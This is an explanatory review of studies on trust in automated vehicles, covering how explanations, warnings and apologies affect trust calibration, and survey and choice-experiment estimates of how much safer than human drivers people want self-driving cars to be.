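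Comparing trust with and without an explanation can show whether explanations raise trust. To show whether they improve calibration, researchers would also have to vary how well the car drives and see whether people who hear explanations are better at telling good driving from bad. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust can't be judged right or wrong without knowing how good the system is.

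Explanations don't always raise trust. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite a 2021 study of partial automation in which drivers who received explanations reported the lowest trust, while a more transparent display led to higher trust. Wischnewski's team describe work in which people who could see more of a system's workings became worse at catching and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

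Kaufman and colleagues showed that wrong explanations can reduce trust in a car that drives well. Fluent explanations could equally make a car that drives badly seem good, if the software that explains the car's actions is separate from the software that drives it.

### Warning before a takeover

At Level 3, a failure reflects worse on the car when it comes without a takeover request. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people each took four short drives in a simulated Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, a visual warning to brake appeared when the gap became dangerous.

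Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. Warnings raised trust most in light traffic, by about 1.07 points, compared with 0.46 in heavy traffic. The measure combined trust in the car with how well people understood it and agreed with its decisions, so part of the difference may be that warnings made the fault easier to understand.

The higher trust seems justified, since a car that reports its own fault is safer than one that doesn't. But nobody worked out how much more trust it deserved. The warnings also didn't prevent a drop in trust in automated driving generally. Before the four drives, 74 percent of people agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterward 28 percent did. Everyone had experienced two silent failures by then, so no group had only failures with a warning.

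A two-stage warning would add an early notice before the urgent one, such as "roadworks in two kilometers, be ready to drive". The driver could look up and understand the road before having to act. Correa-Jullian's experiment had only one warning stage, so it didn't test this. Kunze's heart display worked a little like a first stage, because it sped up well before the takeover request.

Deciding how often the early notice should appear is difficult. Suppose a car needs help on 2 of 100 stretches of road and gives early notice on 10, including both of those. The driver has a 20 percent chance of having to take over after a notice and none without one. The notices are therefore very useful, but eight in ten are not followed by a takeover, and a driver who concludes that the notices are false alarms will be unprepared for the other two.

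### Apologies, explanations and promises

After an error, a car could apologize, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Only the explanation necessarily gives the passenger information about when the car might fail again. An apology admits fault but doesn't change how the car drives. A promise is good evidence of improvement only if something has changed, for instance if the company has fixed the problem with an update and tested it.

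In the van example, one bad junction lowered the driver's trust from 95 to the correct level of 80. An apology that restored it to 95 would have repaired the relationship but made her overtrust the van again. If she had instead lost trust in the van everywhere, an explanation that the system handles motorways and junctions differently could have restored her trust on motorways without changing it at junctions.

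The evidence, including *When Robots Say No*, mostly concerns how much trust comes back. Wischnewski and colleagues describe work by Esterwood and Robert in which repair strategies differently affected people's views of a system's performance, how it works, and its purpose. A single trust score would hide these differences. For example, an apology could plausibly convince people that a company means well without convincing them that its car can detect cyclists.

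Wischnewski's team calls trust unwarranted when it comes from something that doesn't affect reliability, such as a system's reputation or humanlike appearance. By that definition, trust regained through an apology is also unwarranted unless the car improves.

### When it is fair to blame the weather

Luo and colleagues suggested that carmakers could protect trust by presenting errors as externally caused. Sometimes the cause really is external. If a fallen tree blocks the road, telling passengers so stops them from blaming the car for the detour and brings their trust closer to the car's real ability.

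Weather is different because it causes errors through the car's sensors. Suppose a car makes a serious error on 1 dry trip in 1,000 and on 1 rainy trip in 20, and a passenger is correctly told that heavy rain caused an error. If she decides to take the train when it rains, the explanation has helped her trust match the car's ability in both kinds of weather. If she decides that the error doesn't count, the explanation has misled her, because she will still expect 999 good trips in 1,000 in the rain, when the car manages only 950.

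An explanation that blames the weather would be more honest if it added that the sensors work badly in heavy rain and that the error could happen again. Khastgir's explanation of the camera did much the same. Blaming the weather is misleading when the error would have happened anyway, for example because of a software fault that also occurs in sunshine.

Explaining errors by an outside cause seemed to help in the luggage-screening experiment, and it should help with cars whenever people can anticipate that cause. It helps much less if passengers can't see the cause, because they would know only that something outside the car sometimes makes it fail.

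### Whether low trusters need different help

People who trust automated driving too little may well need the opposite correction from people who trust it too much. A driver who naps at the wheel needs to know the system's limits, but a list of those limits may only confirm the fears of someone who expects a good motorway system to fail constantly. That person needs to see what the system does well.

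Researchers can't tell from average trust alone whether a remedy has helped people who trust the car too little or those who trust it too much. Suppose a car succeeds 80 times in 100, and a low truster expects 60 successes and a high truster 90. Their errors are 20 and 10 points, or 15 on average. An advertisement then raises both expectations by 5 points, to 65 and 95. The average expectation is now 80, which looks like perfect calibration, but both people are wrong by 15 points, and the high truster is more dangerous because they overestimate the car by more than before.

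None of the experiments on briefings, displays, explanations or warnings described here compared how people with low and high trust responded to these measures. Correa-Jullian's team collected information about each driver's background but did not include it in their analysis. In the study by Walker's team, riders' scores had standard deviations of about 1 on a five-point scale, so some people could have trusted the car far more or less than the typical rider. Walker's team therefore go too far when they argue that the scores varied so little that personality can't matter much and one design should help most people.

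Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to the same information. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect of advance information about a system's reliability and reputation depended on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy thinking things through.

Wintersberger and Riener propose that the car should estimate how much each driver trusts it and send personal messages to correct distrust or overtrust. They recognize that repeating the same message could make drivers less attentive. The car could also mistake a careful driver's frequent glances at the road for distrust. Reassuring that driver, whose trust was already appropriate, would lead them to trust the car too much.

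*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that could show whether calibration, the match between trust and ability, depends on a person's general tendency to trust. The researchers would first measure how much about 100 Americans trust machines and other people. Participants would then sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with an automated helper that can handle 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pieces. They could hand over any share of the work, and every 20 pieces they would say how much they trusted the helper. This would put trust, reliance and ability on comparable scales. A missed piece would lose them one point, though, so the experiment would not test trust when people are in physical danger, such as in a car driving toward a wall.

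## How do people weigh benefit against risk?

People who see more benefit and less risk in automated vehicles trust them more, and in two American surveys these judgments were the best predictors of trust. Neither survey shows how much benefit people need before they accept a given risk. Experiments in which people choose between rides or cars at different prices come closer to measuring this. They suggest that people with little trust require more benefit, but not whether this is because they are less willing to accept the same risk or because they see more risk.

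### What best predicts trust

Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, surveyed 1,175 people in the United States online and kept 1,054 valid responses. Participants rated the risk and benefit of using an automated vehicle from 1 to 7, and also rated how much they would trust one. They answered questions about their knowledge, their feelings while driving and whether they would let children ride alone in an automated vehicle. More than three quarters had never been in one, so the survey measured initial trust.

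A machine-learning model then predicted from the other answers whether a person trusted automated vehicles (a rating of 5 to 7) or distrusted them (1 to 3), and was right for 85.5 percent of people. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was right for 83.1 percent, and guessing that everyone trusted them would have been right for 59 percent. The two groups add up to 1,054 people, so it is unclear what happened to anyone who answered 4.

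The researchers ranked the answers using SHAP, a method that measures how much each answer changes the model's prediction, averaged over every possible combination of the other answers. For example, if a high benefit rating and good knowledge lead to a predicted trust of 5, and adding that the person has ridden in an automated vehicle raises the prediction to 7, that answer's contribution for this combination is 2.

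The table shows the total credit for six answers across all 1,054 people surveyed. The third column converts the average credit per person into the factor by which each answer typically raised or lowered the predicted odds of trusting.

| Answer | Total main effect | Typical change in the odds | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 946 | 2.5 times | 0.61 |
| Risk | 543 | 1.7 times | −0.37 |
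| Knowledge of automated vehicles | 266 | 1.3 times | 0.41 |
| Eagerness to adopt new technology | 235 | 1.2 times | 0.42 |
| Excitement when driving | 233 | 1.2 times | 0.25 |
| Years of driving | 191 | 1.2 times | −0.24 |

Benefit was the strongest predictor of trust by a wide margin under SHAP, and risk came second. The ranking depends partly on the method, because risk has a slightly weaker correlation with trust than knowledge or eagerness does. Risk may rank higher under SHAP because knowledgeable and eager people also tend to see more benefit, so knowledge and eagerness add less information once the model includes benefit.

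Kaufman and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy with their 1,457 young adults. Their model used 130 items to sort people into low and high trusters. They then ran it again with only the risk and benefit items, and once more without them. Guessing would score 50 percent on their accuracy measure.

| Items the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 130 | 85.8% |
| Risk and benefit only | 84.6% |
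| Everything except risk and benefit | 73.8% |

Removing risk and benefit caused a drop of 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 for removing everything else. Personality, driving style and the need for control added very little, although earlier researchers reported that such traits matter.

People considered more than crashes when weighing risks and benefits. After their overall view of the trade-off, the most important items were whether they thought automated vehicles would reduce accidents, be easy to use and make driving more fun, and how much they worried about giving up control. Someone who loves driving might therefore see little benefit even in a car they consider safe.

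### Why the rankings don't reveal a threshold

Kaufman's low and high trusters differed most in how they rated the overall trade-off between risk and benefit. On the seven-point scale, where 7 meant all benefit and no risk, low trusters averaged 3.23 and high trusters 4.63. This single rating can't show whether low trusters see more risk, see less benefit or weigh the same risk more heavily.

Both surveys also collected their data in one sitting, so their correlations don't show whether people trust automated vehicles because they seem safe or rate them as safe because they already trust them. Two of the ten items in Kaufman's trust score are also about danger, an overlap with perceived risk that Ayoub's survey avoids by using a single question about trust.

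Neither survey measured adoption. Kaufman's paper argues that people will choose automated vehicles only when the benefits "far outpace" those of ordinary cars, but its evidence shows only that people who believe in the benefits trust the vehicles more.

Dividing the ratings doesn't produce a ratio of benefit to risk either. The scale has no true zero, so a 6 isn't twice as much benefit as a 3. If one person rates benefit 6 and risk 4, and another rates benefit 3 and risk 2, both have a ratio of 1.5. If the researchers had numbered the same seven boxes from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the ratios would have been 1.67 and 2.

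The ratio of benefit to risk explains little about why one of two people whose answers Ayoub and colleagues examined in detail trusted automated vehicles and the other did not. The person who trusted them rated the risk 7, the highest possible score, and the benefit 6, a ratio of 0.86. The other rated the risk 5 and the benefit 4, which gives a similar ratio of 0.80. The person who trusted automated vehicles had ridden in one, rated their own knowledge 7 and had been driving for 4 years, while the other rated their knowledge 2 and had been driving for 21 years.

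SHAP totals depend on how much people's answers vary, so the totals of 946 for benefit and 543 for risk don't mean that people weigh benefit 1.7 times as heavily as risk. If nearly everyone had rated the risk 5, its total would have been close to zero, however much people cared about it. The totals show which answers help to tell people apart, not what anyone would give up to be safer.

### One feeling behind both ratings

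People do not judge risk and benefit independently. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a technology by the feeling it gives them. According to *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, this feeling influences judgments of both risk and benefit, especially when the judgment is complex and people have little mental capacity to spare. This probably applies to most people asked about a self-driving car they have never ridden in.

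The affect heuristic makes people with low trust look more different from people with high trust than they are. A woman who enjoyed a demonstration ride might rate the benefit 6 and the risk 2, while a man who remembers a video of a crash might rate the benefit 2 and the risk 6. A researcher could count these as two differences between them, although one difference in feeling produced both. The heuristic also means an advertisement about shorter commutes might lower perceived risk without mentioning safety.

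Some people see automated vehicles as both beneficial and risky. In Ayoub's survey, 71 percent rated them as beneficial and 57 percent rated them as risky, so at least 28 percent must have done both.

*Self-driving vehicles* (Liu, Ma and Zuo, 2019) reports three studies, with 1,258 participants in total, that compared reactions to self-driving vehicles with and without a description of environmental benefits. In two of the studies, people who read about the benefits were more accepting of the risk and more willing to ride. The third study estimated how much risk people would accept. The estimate was also higher for people who read about the benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

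This could mean that people accepted more risk in exchange for cleaner air, which would fit a threshold. But in the study that looked for an explanation, people who read about the benefits also trusted the vehicles more, and that trust, not weaker negative feelings, accounted for their greater acceptance. If reading about the benefits simply made the vehicles seem safer, people may not have been accepting more risk.

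*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports a similar pattern. In one experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi as safe as the average human driver. Half imagined a human at the wheel and half a self-driving car. They rated their fear and dread, their trust in the driving, and how acceptable they found the risk. Students found the same risk less acceptable in the self-driving car. Lower trust explained this difference, but stronger fear did not. In a further experiment, both trust and negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car.

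A person could consider the risk of a robotaxi acceptable and still be too frightened to get in. The evidence that trust matters more than fear is weaker than it looks, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, and trusting a car's driving is close to believing the car is safe.

### Trust in companies and regulators

People who can't judge the technology themselves may judge the organizations behind it. Researchers use the term "social trust" for confidence in the people and institutions that manage a technology. Kaufman's team suggests that many people recognize that automated vehicles will work well only if their manufacturers and regulators do their jobs well.

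Low trusters in the survey rated their trust in technology companies at 2.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.09 for high trusters. Among all 130 items, trust in technology companies ranked 8th, trust in carmakers 10th and trust in government 14th. When the researchers removed the risk and benefit items, trust in technology companies and trust in carmakers became the two strongest predictors.

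This suggests that social trust works largely through perceived risk and benefit. If someone distrusts a company, they may assume that its cars are dangerous and its promises exaggerated. Once the model accounts for how risky they think the car is, their opinion of the company adds little to its prediction of acceptance. *Public Acceptance of Fully Automated Driving* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) relates acceptance to social trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit.

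A better car may not change the minds of people with low social trust. A person who distrusts a robotaxi company may also distrust the safety figures it publishes, and so see as much risk as before.

### A formal adoption threshold

The threshold *k*, the lowest ratio of benefit to risk at which a person would adopt, becomes precise once both are in a common unit such as money. The benefit *B* is then what a trip in the automated vehicle is worth to a person beyond their usual alternative, in pounds. The risk *R* is the extra harm they expect, which is the extra chance of a crash as they see it multiplied by how much a crash would cost them. They adopt if

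*B* > *k* × *R*

A person with *k* = 1 accepts a pound of expected harm for a little over a pound of benefit, while a person with *k* = 3 requires more than three pounds of benefit for the same harm.

Some people may also be reluctant to ride without a driver however safe the car is, perhaps because they would miss the company or dislike giving up control. If overcoming that reluctance takes a fixed amount *F*, they adopt if

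*B* > *k* × *R* + *F*

If a person requires a fixed benefit *F* plus *k* times the expected harm, the ratio of benefit to risk they require rises as the risk falls. Suppose *k* is 2 and *F* is £1. When the expected harm is £1, the person needs £3 of benefit, a ratio of 3. If the car becomes ten times safer, the expected harm falls to 10 pence and they need £1.20, a ratio of 12. A survey that recorded only the ratio would suggest that they had become more demanding about risk, even though *k* is still 2.

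One claim is that people with low trust need a higher ratio of benefit to risk. This could be because their *k* is higher or because their *F* is higher. The two explanations call for different remedies, since making the car safer reduces *k* × *R* but not *F*.

### How choice experiments put a price on risk

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay for Features* (2019) uses answers from 1,507 adults in New York City, who each made seven choices. One sample question offered a ride with a driver (6 minutes of walking and waiting, then 38 minutes in the vehicle), a driverless ride (9 minutes, then 50) and the person's current way of travelling (12 minutes, then 48). The options also differed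 in cost.

With two options, the usual model gives each person a score for how much more the automated ride appeals to them than the ordinary one:

score = *a* − *c* × extra fare − *t* × extra minutes − *s* × extra crash risk

The probability of choosing the automated ride is 1 / (1 + *e*^−score), so a score of 0 means a 50 percent chance. Researchers find the values of *a*, *c*, *t* and *s* that best match people's choices. Each value means little alone, but dividing by *c* converts it to money, so a minute is worth *t*/*c* pounds and a unit of crash risk is worth *s*/*c* pounds.

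Suppose *c* is 0.4 per pound, and *s* is 0.8 for each extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would cost the rider £10,000. People then want 0.8/0.4 = £2 off the fare to accept that extra chance. The expected harm is £10,000 / 10,000 = £1, so *k* is 2. The constant *a* measures any liking or dislike of automated rides that the listed features don't explain, so the fixed reluctance *F* is −*a*/*c*.

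Few experiments include crash risk, so most estimate how much people value other things, such as travel time. *Would being driven affect time value* (2019) asked people to choose between driving their own car and taking a ride-hailing service, which stood in for an automated vehicle. People valued travel time 13 percent less when someone else drove. If shortening a drive by an hour is worth £10 to someone, shortening a ride by an hour is worth £8.70. Not driving is therefore worth only £1.30 an hour to them, which is a small benefit to weigh against even a modest perceived risk.

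### What a point of trust is worth

In *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, Yin, Cherchi and colleagues (2024) estimated how trust affects the choice between an automated taxi and one with a driver. They surveyed 509 people in Newcastle, England, and 544 in Toronto. Each person made eight choices between taxis that differed in fare, travel time, waiting time, customer reviews and how many people had used them that day. Some of the automated taxis were electric. Participants also rated their agreement with three statements about trust, adapted from Liu, Yang and Xu. Two were about the companies and authorities responsible for automated taxis, and one was about whether the taxis are reliable on busy streets.

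Dividing the published coefficients by the one for fare gives these values.

| | Newcastle | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| One minute less in the taxi | £0.20 | C$0.43 |
| One minute less waiting | £0.24 | C$0.41 |
| One more point of trust | £4.91 | C$9.91 |
| Standard deviation of people's remaining preference for or against automated taxis | £2.85 | C$8.27 |

One point of trust is roughly one point on the five-point scale people used to answer the statements. Someone in Newcastle with one point less trust would need the automated taxi to be about £5 cheaper, or 25 minutes faster, to be equally likely to choose it. People who gave the same answers still differed a good deal, and in Toronto the unexplained spread between them was almost as large as the effect of one point of trust.

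The coefficients also imply a break-even level of trust. A woman over 30 in Newcastle would be equally likely to choose either of two petrol taxis, identical except that one has no driver, if her trust were about 3.6. The equivalent level in Toronto is about 3.4. Each pound off the automated fare lowers the Newcastle level by 0.2.

This evidence comes closest to supporting the claim that people with low trust need more benefit, because they need a larger discount. But the choices didn't include crash risk, and in the model, trust changes the appeal of every automated taxi by a fixed amount, whatever the crash risk. In the formula above, the discount therefore measures a mixture of *k* × *R* and *F*.

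Yin and colleagues also found signs that the discount reflects perceived risk. People who worried less about malfunctions and accidents trusted the taxis more, as did people who worried less about crime in a driverless taxi, though this effect was weaker. These worries had no significant effect on choices beyond their effect through trust. The £5 may therefore largely compensate low trusters for the greater danger they see, in which case their *k* could be the same as anyone else's.

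### Liability, losses and risk-takers

For *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers' Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liang, Qian and colleagues asked 910 people in five Chinese cities in 2022 to choose between a conventional car, a private automated car and a shared automated car. The conventional car cost between 80,000 and 400,000 yuan, depending on each person's budget, and the private automated car cost the same or up to 60 percent more.

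On average, people would pay about 28,300 yuan extra for a private automated car if they were not liable for its crashes (95 percent confidence interval: 18,300 to 38,300). They would pay 30,100 yuan for a step up in data privacy and 29,300 yuan for being able to do other things while travelling. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher amounts, apparently because of rounding.

The result suggests that part of the perceived risk is legal and financial, and governments can reduce that part without changing the car. Freedom from liability doesn't make people safer, though, and a person who is badly hurt gains little from knowing that the manufacturer will pay.

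Liang and colleagues also found that people cared more about losses than gains. An extra 1,000 yuan a year in running costs reduced the automated car's appeal as much as adding 3,500 yuan to its price. Saving 1,000 yuan a year increased its appeal only as much as cutting about 100 yuan from the price, an effect not statistically different from zero. The paper nevertheless reports that people would pay 3,500 yuan for each 1,000 yuan saved, which applies the figure for losses to gains.

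If people also treat extra danger as a loss and convenience as a gain, the benefit they require will depend on what they compare the car with. Someone who already rides in human-driven taxis might see a robotaxi's new kinds of error as a loss. Someone who can't drive and has no other way to travel might see a large gain and require much less benefit before adopting.

The same experiment measured willingness to take risks, which is close to *k*, with a questionnaire about whether people liked frightening things, new experiences and unfamiliar products. People who scored one standard deviation higher were more likely to choose an automated car, as if its price were about 49,000 yuan lower. This effect was larger than the value of removing liability. The unexplained spread in preferences for private automated cars was larger still, with a standard deviation of about 93,000 yuan.

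Liang's team also measured risk aversion and loss aversion more directly, by having people choose between imaginary lotteries with prizes of up to 8.5 million yuan. In their best model, less risk-averse people were more likely to choose shared automated cars, but risk aversion made no significant difference for private ones, and loss aversion made no significant difference for either. The questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with the lottery results.

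A person's willingness to take risks may not be a stable trait that gives them the same *k* in every situation. The model also did not include trust, and people who enjoy risks may see automated cars as less dangerous to begin with.

### Experiments that vary safety itself

The most direct way to estimate *k* is to vary the chance of a crash. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 people in South Korea to choose among cars that differed in yearly accident probability, price, who was responsible for accidents, whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians, and whether its algorithm was personalized. A lower accident probability made people substantially more likely to choose a car, and so did making the manufacturer or software developer responsible. Whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians had no significant effect overall.

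People's choices therefore respond to both stated safety and price, as they must if people need a minimum benefit before accepting a given risk. Kim and colleagues highlight differences by gender, income, and whether people live in the city or the country, not by trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with low trust want a larger discount per unit of risk.

*Reliability, Resilience, and Alerts* (2025) asked 403 Americans to choose between vehicles that differed in reliability, how well their sensors coped and what they did when they failed. The last of these connects the two claims about low trusters, because failing safely reduces the harm from an error without making errors rarer. A person could accept more frequent errors from a car that always pulls over gently than from one that sometimes swerves.

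Even in an experiment that compared low and high trusters, researchers could mistake disbelief for a high threshold. Suppose participants read in the questionnaire that the automated taxi adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, but a low truster assumes the real figure is three times as high. If their *k* is 2, as in the earlier example, they will want £6 off the fare instead of £2. Researchers who assume they believed the questionnaire will calculate a *k* of 6. They could catch the mistake by asking participants what they think the chance of a crash is.

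## How much safer than a human driver must the vehicle be?

Most people want an automated vehicle to be safer than a human driver, but estimates of how much safer differ widely. The most quoted figure, four to five times as safe, comes from surveys in China and South Korea. A Dutch experiment suggests about half that, while many Americans want a level of safety that cars may never reach.

Researchers often express the safety people require as a safety multiple, the number of times safer than human driving people say the vehicle must be. A car with a multiple of 4 has one crash for every four human drivers would have over the same distance, or 75 percent fewer. A car that avoids a share *p* of crashes has a multiple of 1 / (1 − *p*).

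### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated how many times safer self-driving vehicles must be than human-driven ones, without asking respondents to name a number. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and other public places in Tianjin, China. Of the 499 people whose answers counted, 239 judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and 260 judged those of self-driving ones.

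Everyone first read some statistics about road deaths. They then rated a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to each group's answers. For a yearly risk of death *x*, the curves were:

human-driven: share accepting = −0.079 × ln(*x*) − 0.535

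self-driving: share accepting = −0.072 × ln(*x*) − 0.539

At a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 37 percent of people would accept human-driven vehicles and 29 percent would accept self-driving ones. To estimate how many times safer self-driving cars must be, the researchers compared the risks that the same share of people would accept from each. Half the people accepted a yearly risk of about 2.1 in a million from human drivers but only 0.5 in a million from self-driving cars, about four times lower.

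*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and set the results beside the Chinese ones.

| Share of people who accept the risk | Multiple in China | Multiple in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Average from 30% to 80% | 4.7 | 5.5 |

"Four to five" is a rough average of figures ranging from 3 to almost 9. The multiples were mostly lower for less serious crashes. They averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China for injuries, and 3.5 in both countries for property damage.

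### What the figure compares

Each person in these surveys judged only one kind of vehicle, so the finding that self-driving cars must be four or five times as safe comes from comparing two groups' answers. A small gap between the groups can produce a large multiple because acceptance rises so slowly as risk falls. On the Chinese curve for self-driving cars, halving the risk raises acceptance by only about 5 percentage points. About 40 percent of people accepted self-driving cars at the risk level that half accepted from human drivers. Closing that 10-point gap takes two halvings of the risk, which gives a multiple of 4. A 5-point gap would have given a multiple of 2, and a 15-point gap a multiple of 8.

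Each group had about 250 people, so chance alone could move the gap by several points. The similar result in South Korea is the best reason to think the Chinese figure isn't due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the multiple compares self-driving cars with the human driving that people say they would accept, which is much safer than actual human driving. China had about 188 road deaths a year per million people, roughly 90 times the rate that half the respondents accepted from human drivers.

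On the same curves, only about 15 percent of the Chinese respondents would accept human-driven traffic at its real death rate, and the same share would accept self-driving cars that were two to three times as safe. The Korean curves also give a multiple between two and three at South Korea's real death rate. If the aim is for people to find self-driving cars as acceptable as today's traffic, these surveys support a safety multiple of 2.5 better than one of 4 or 5.

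### Tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

In industrial safety, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with for its benefits, while a broadly acceptable risk is so low that few people worry about it. Liu and colleagues applied these categories to self-driving cars. A car less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, one four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and one about a hundred times safer than current traffic would be broadly acceptable.

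A press release, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), expressed the tolerable level as a 75 to 80 percent cut in current road deaths. But the survey's multiple was not relative to current deaths. On the Chinese curve, fewer than one person in five would accept a self-driving car 4.5 times as safe as current traffic.

The hundredfold figure comes from the risk that half the respondents accepted from self-driving cars, which was about 350 times lower than the global average of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people. That is about as safe as trains and commercial flights. Most of the gap has nothing to do with automation. In the Chinese data, the risk that half the people would accept from human drivers was about 90 times lower than the actual risk in traffic, and the risk they would accept from self-driving cars was only another 4 times lower. People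 travel by road every day at risks they say they would reject, so their answers are a poor predictor of the risks they will tolerate.

The researchers also asked 120 South Koreans, mostly of student age, to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, and compared their answers with those of 137 students who had imagined an ordinary taxi. The two groups found the risk about equally acceptable (4.61 and 4.62 out of 10). Willingness to ride was slightly lower for the self-driving taxi (5.58 against 6.04), but the difference was not statistically significant. People still reported much more fear of the self-driving taxi.

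This is consistent with people requiring a vehicle five times as safe as a human driver, but also with a smaller multiple. Students who had imagined a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver rated its risk just half a point less acceptable than an ordinary taxi's. A taxi twice as safe, which nobody tested, might have closed most of that gap.

The team called its first survey "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*. Engineers have still used the survey's number. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites it as society's expectation, then derives technical requirements from railway standards.

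### Safer than the average driver, or safer than me?

Safety requirements stated as a multiple usually use the average driver as the baseline, but few people think of themselves as average drivers. When Svenson (1981) asked people to compare their driving with that of others in the same experiment, most placed themselves well above the median. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* reports a successful replication with 1,203 people.

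This effect raises the multiple people ask for. If a driver believes their own risk is a share *r* of the average, and wants a car *m* times as safe as themselves, the multiple they demand is

*M* = *m* / *r*

Suppose a driver thinks their own risk is half the average and wants a car twice as safe as they are. They want a car that is 2 / 0.5 = 4 times as safe as the average driver. If their driving is actually average, that car would be four times as safe as they are, even though they believe they asked for one twice as safe.

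Most drivers seem to want *m* above 1. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most people in an online American sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be. This held for feeling reasonably safe in one, buying one and allowing them on public roads. A person's own ability is a strange standard for allowing the cars on public roads, because a car that drives worse than a careful driver could still improve safety by replacing a drunk one.

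In a Harvard study described in *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, about 77 percent of participants rated themselves better drivers than automated vehicles, and people preferred more automation for others than for themselves. Confidence in one's own driving should matter less to people who aren't driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research by Hulse and colleagues (2018) in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favorably than drivers did.

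Some of this confidence may be justified, because most drivers can be safer than the mean, though not safer than the median. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers have half the average number of crashes, and the other ten have five and a half times the average. The 90 would be right to think they are twice as safe as average, and switching to a car as safe as the average driver would double their risk.

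### Self-confidence and aversion to algorithms

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two explanations for why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. People may overrate their own driving, and they may hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In the first survey, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel used a slider to show how safe a ride-sharing car must be before they would ride in it. The scale ran from 0, meaning as many accidents as the average driver has, to 100, meaning none. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record the company knew.

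Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent, so the typical respondent claimed to have about a third of the average driver's accident risk. By that estimate, a car would have to be about 3 times as safe as the average driver to match the respondent's own driving, and about 6 times as safe to halve the respondent's risk.

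People who rated themselves above a given level of safety were much less likely to accept a self-driving car at that level. At the 75 and 90 percent levels, their odds of accepting it were about a quarter of other people's. Self-rating predicted acceptance better than age or gender. People also demanded more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers, although the difference was significant only at the 75 and 90 percent levels.

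The link with self-rating might partly reflect the method, because people answered both questions on similar sliders, one straight after the other, and anyone inclined to pick high numbers would do so twice. The team's third study, with 1,925 people recruited online, is a better test of whether self-rating causes the demand for safety. Half of them learned about the better-than-average effect before answering, which lowered their rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less safety from human drivers but not significantly less from self-driving cars.

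Overall, people wanted self-driving cars to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and human drivers to be safer than 68 percent. If people set these demands by comparing the car with themselves, both should have fallen. Perhaps people choose a number near 80 on a slider to mean "very safe."

### Percentages, percentiles and tiny risks

The slider's scale affects the result. On a percentage scale, moving the slider from 50 to 60 raises the implied safety multiple from 2 to 2.5, while moving it from 80 to 90 raises the multiple from 5 to 10, and an answer of 100 implies an infinite multiple. If one person answers 50 and another answers 90, their average is 70 percent, a multiple of 3.3, but the average of their two multiples is 6.

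Researchers can't convert percentiles into multiples unless they know how crashes are distributed among drivers. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, a car slightly more than twice as safe as the average would be safer than all of them. Asking for a car safer than 79 percent of drivers could therefore be a modest demand. Shariff's second survey also explained safety with percentages, such as a car 10 percent safer than average, but asked for answers as percentiles. The team suspects that many people in the first survey had mistaken the percentages for percentiles.

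The risk of dying in a crash is so small that even making a vehicle many times safer can make little practical difference. Shariff's team puts an American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 572, which gives the following values.

| Times as safe as human drivers | Deaths avoided out of 100 | Lifetime chance of dying in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 572 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 in 636 |
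| 2 | 50 | 1 in 1,144 |
| 4 | 75 | 1 in 2,288 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 in 2,860 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 in 5,720 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 in 57,200 |

For every 100 deaths with human drivers, vehicles twice as safe would avoid 50. Going from five to ten times as safe would avoid only 10 more, raising the total from 80 to 90.

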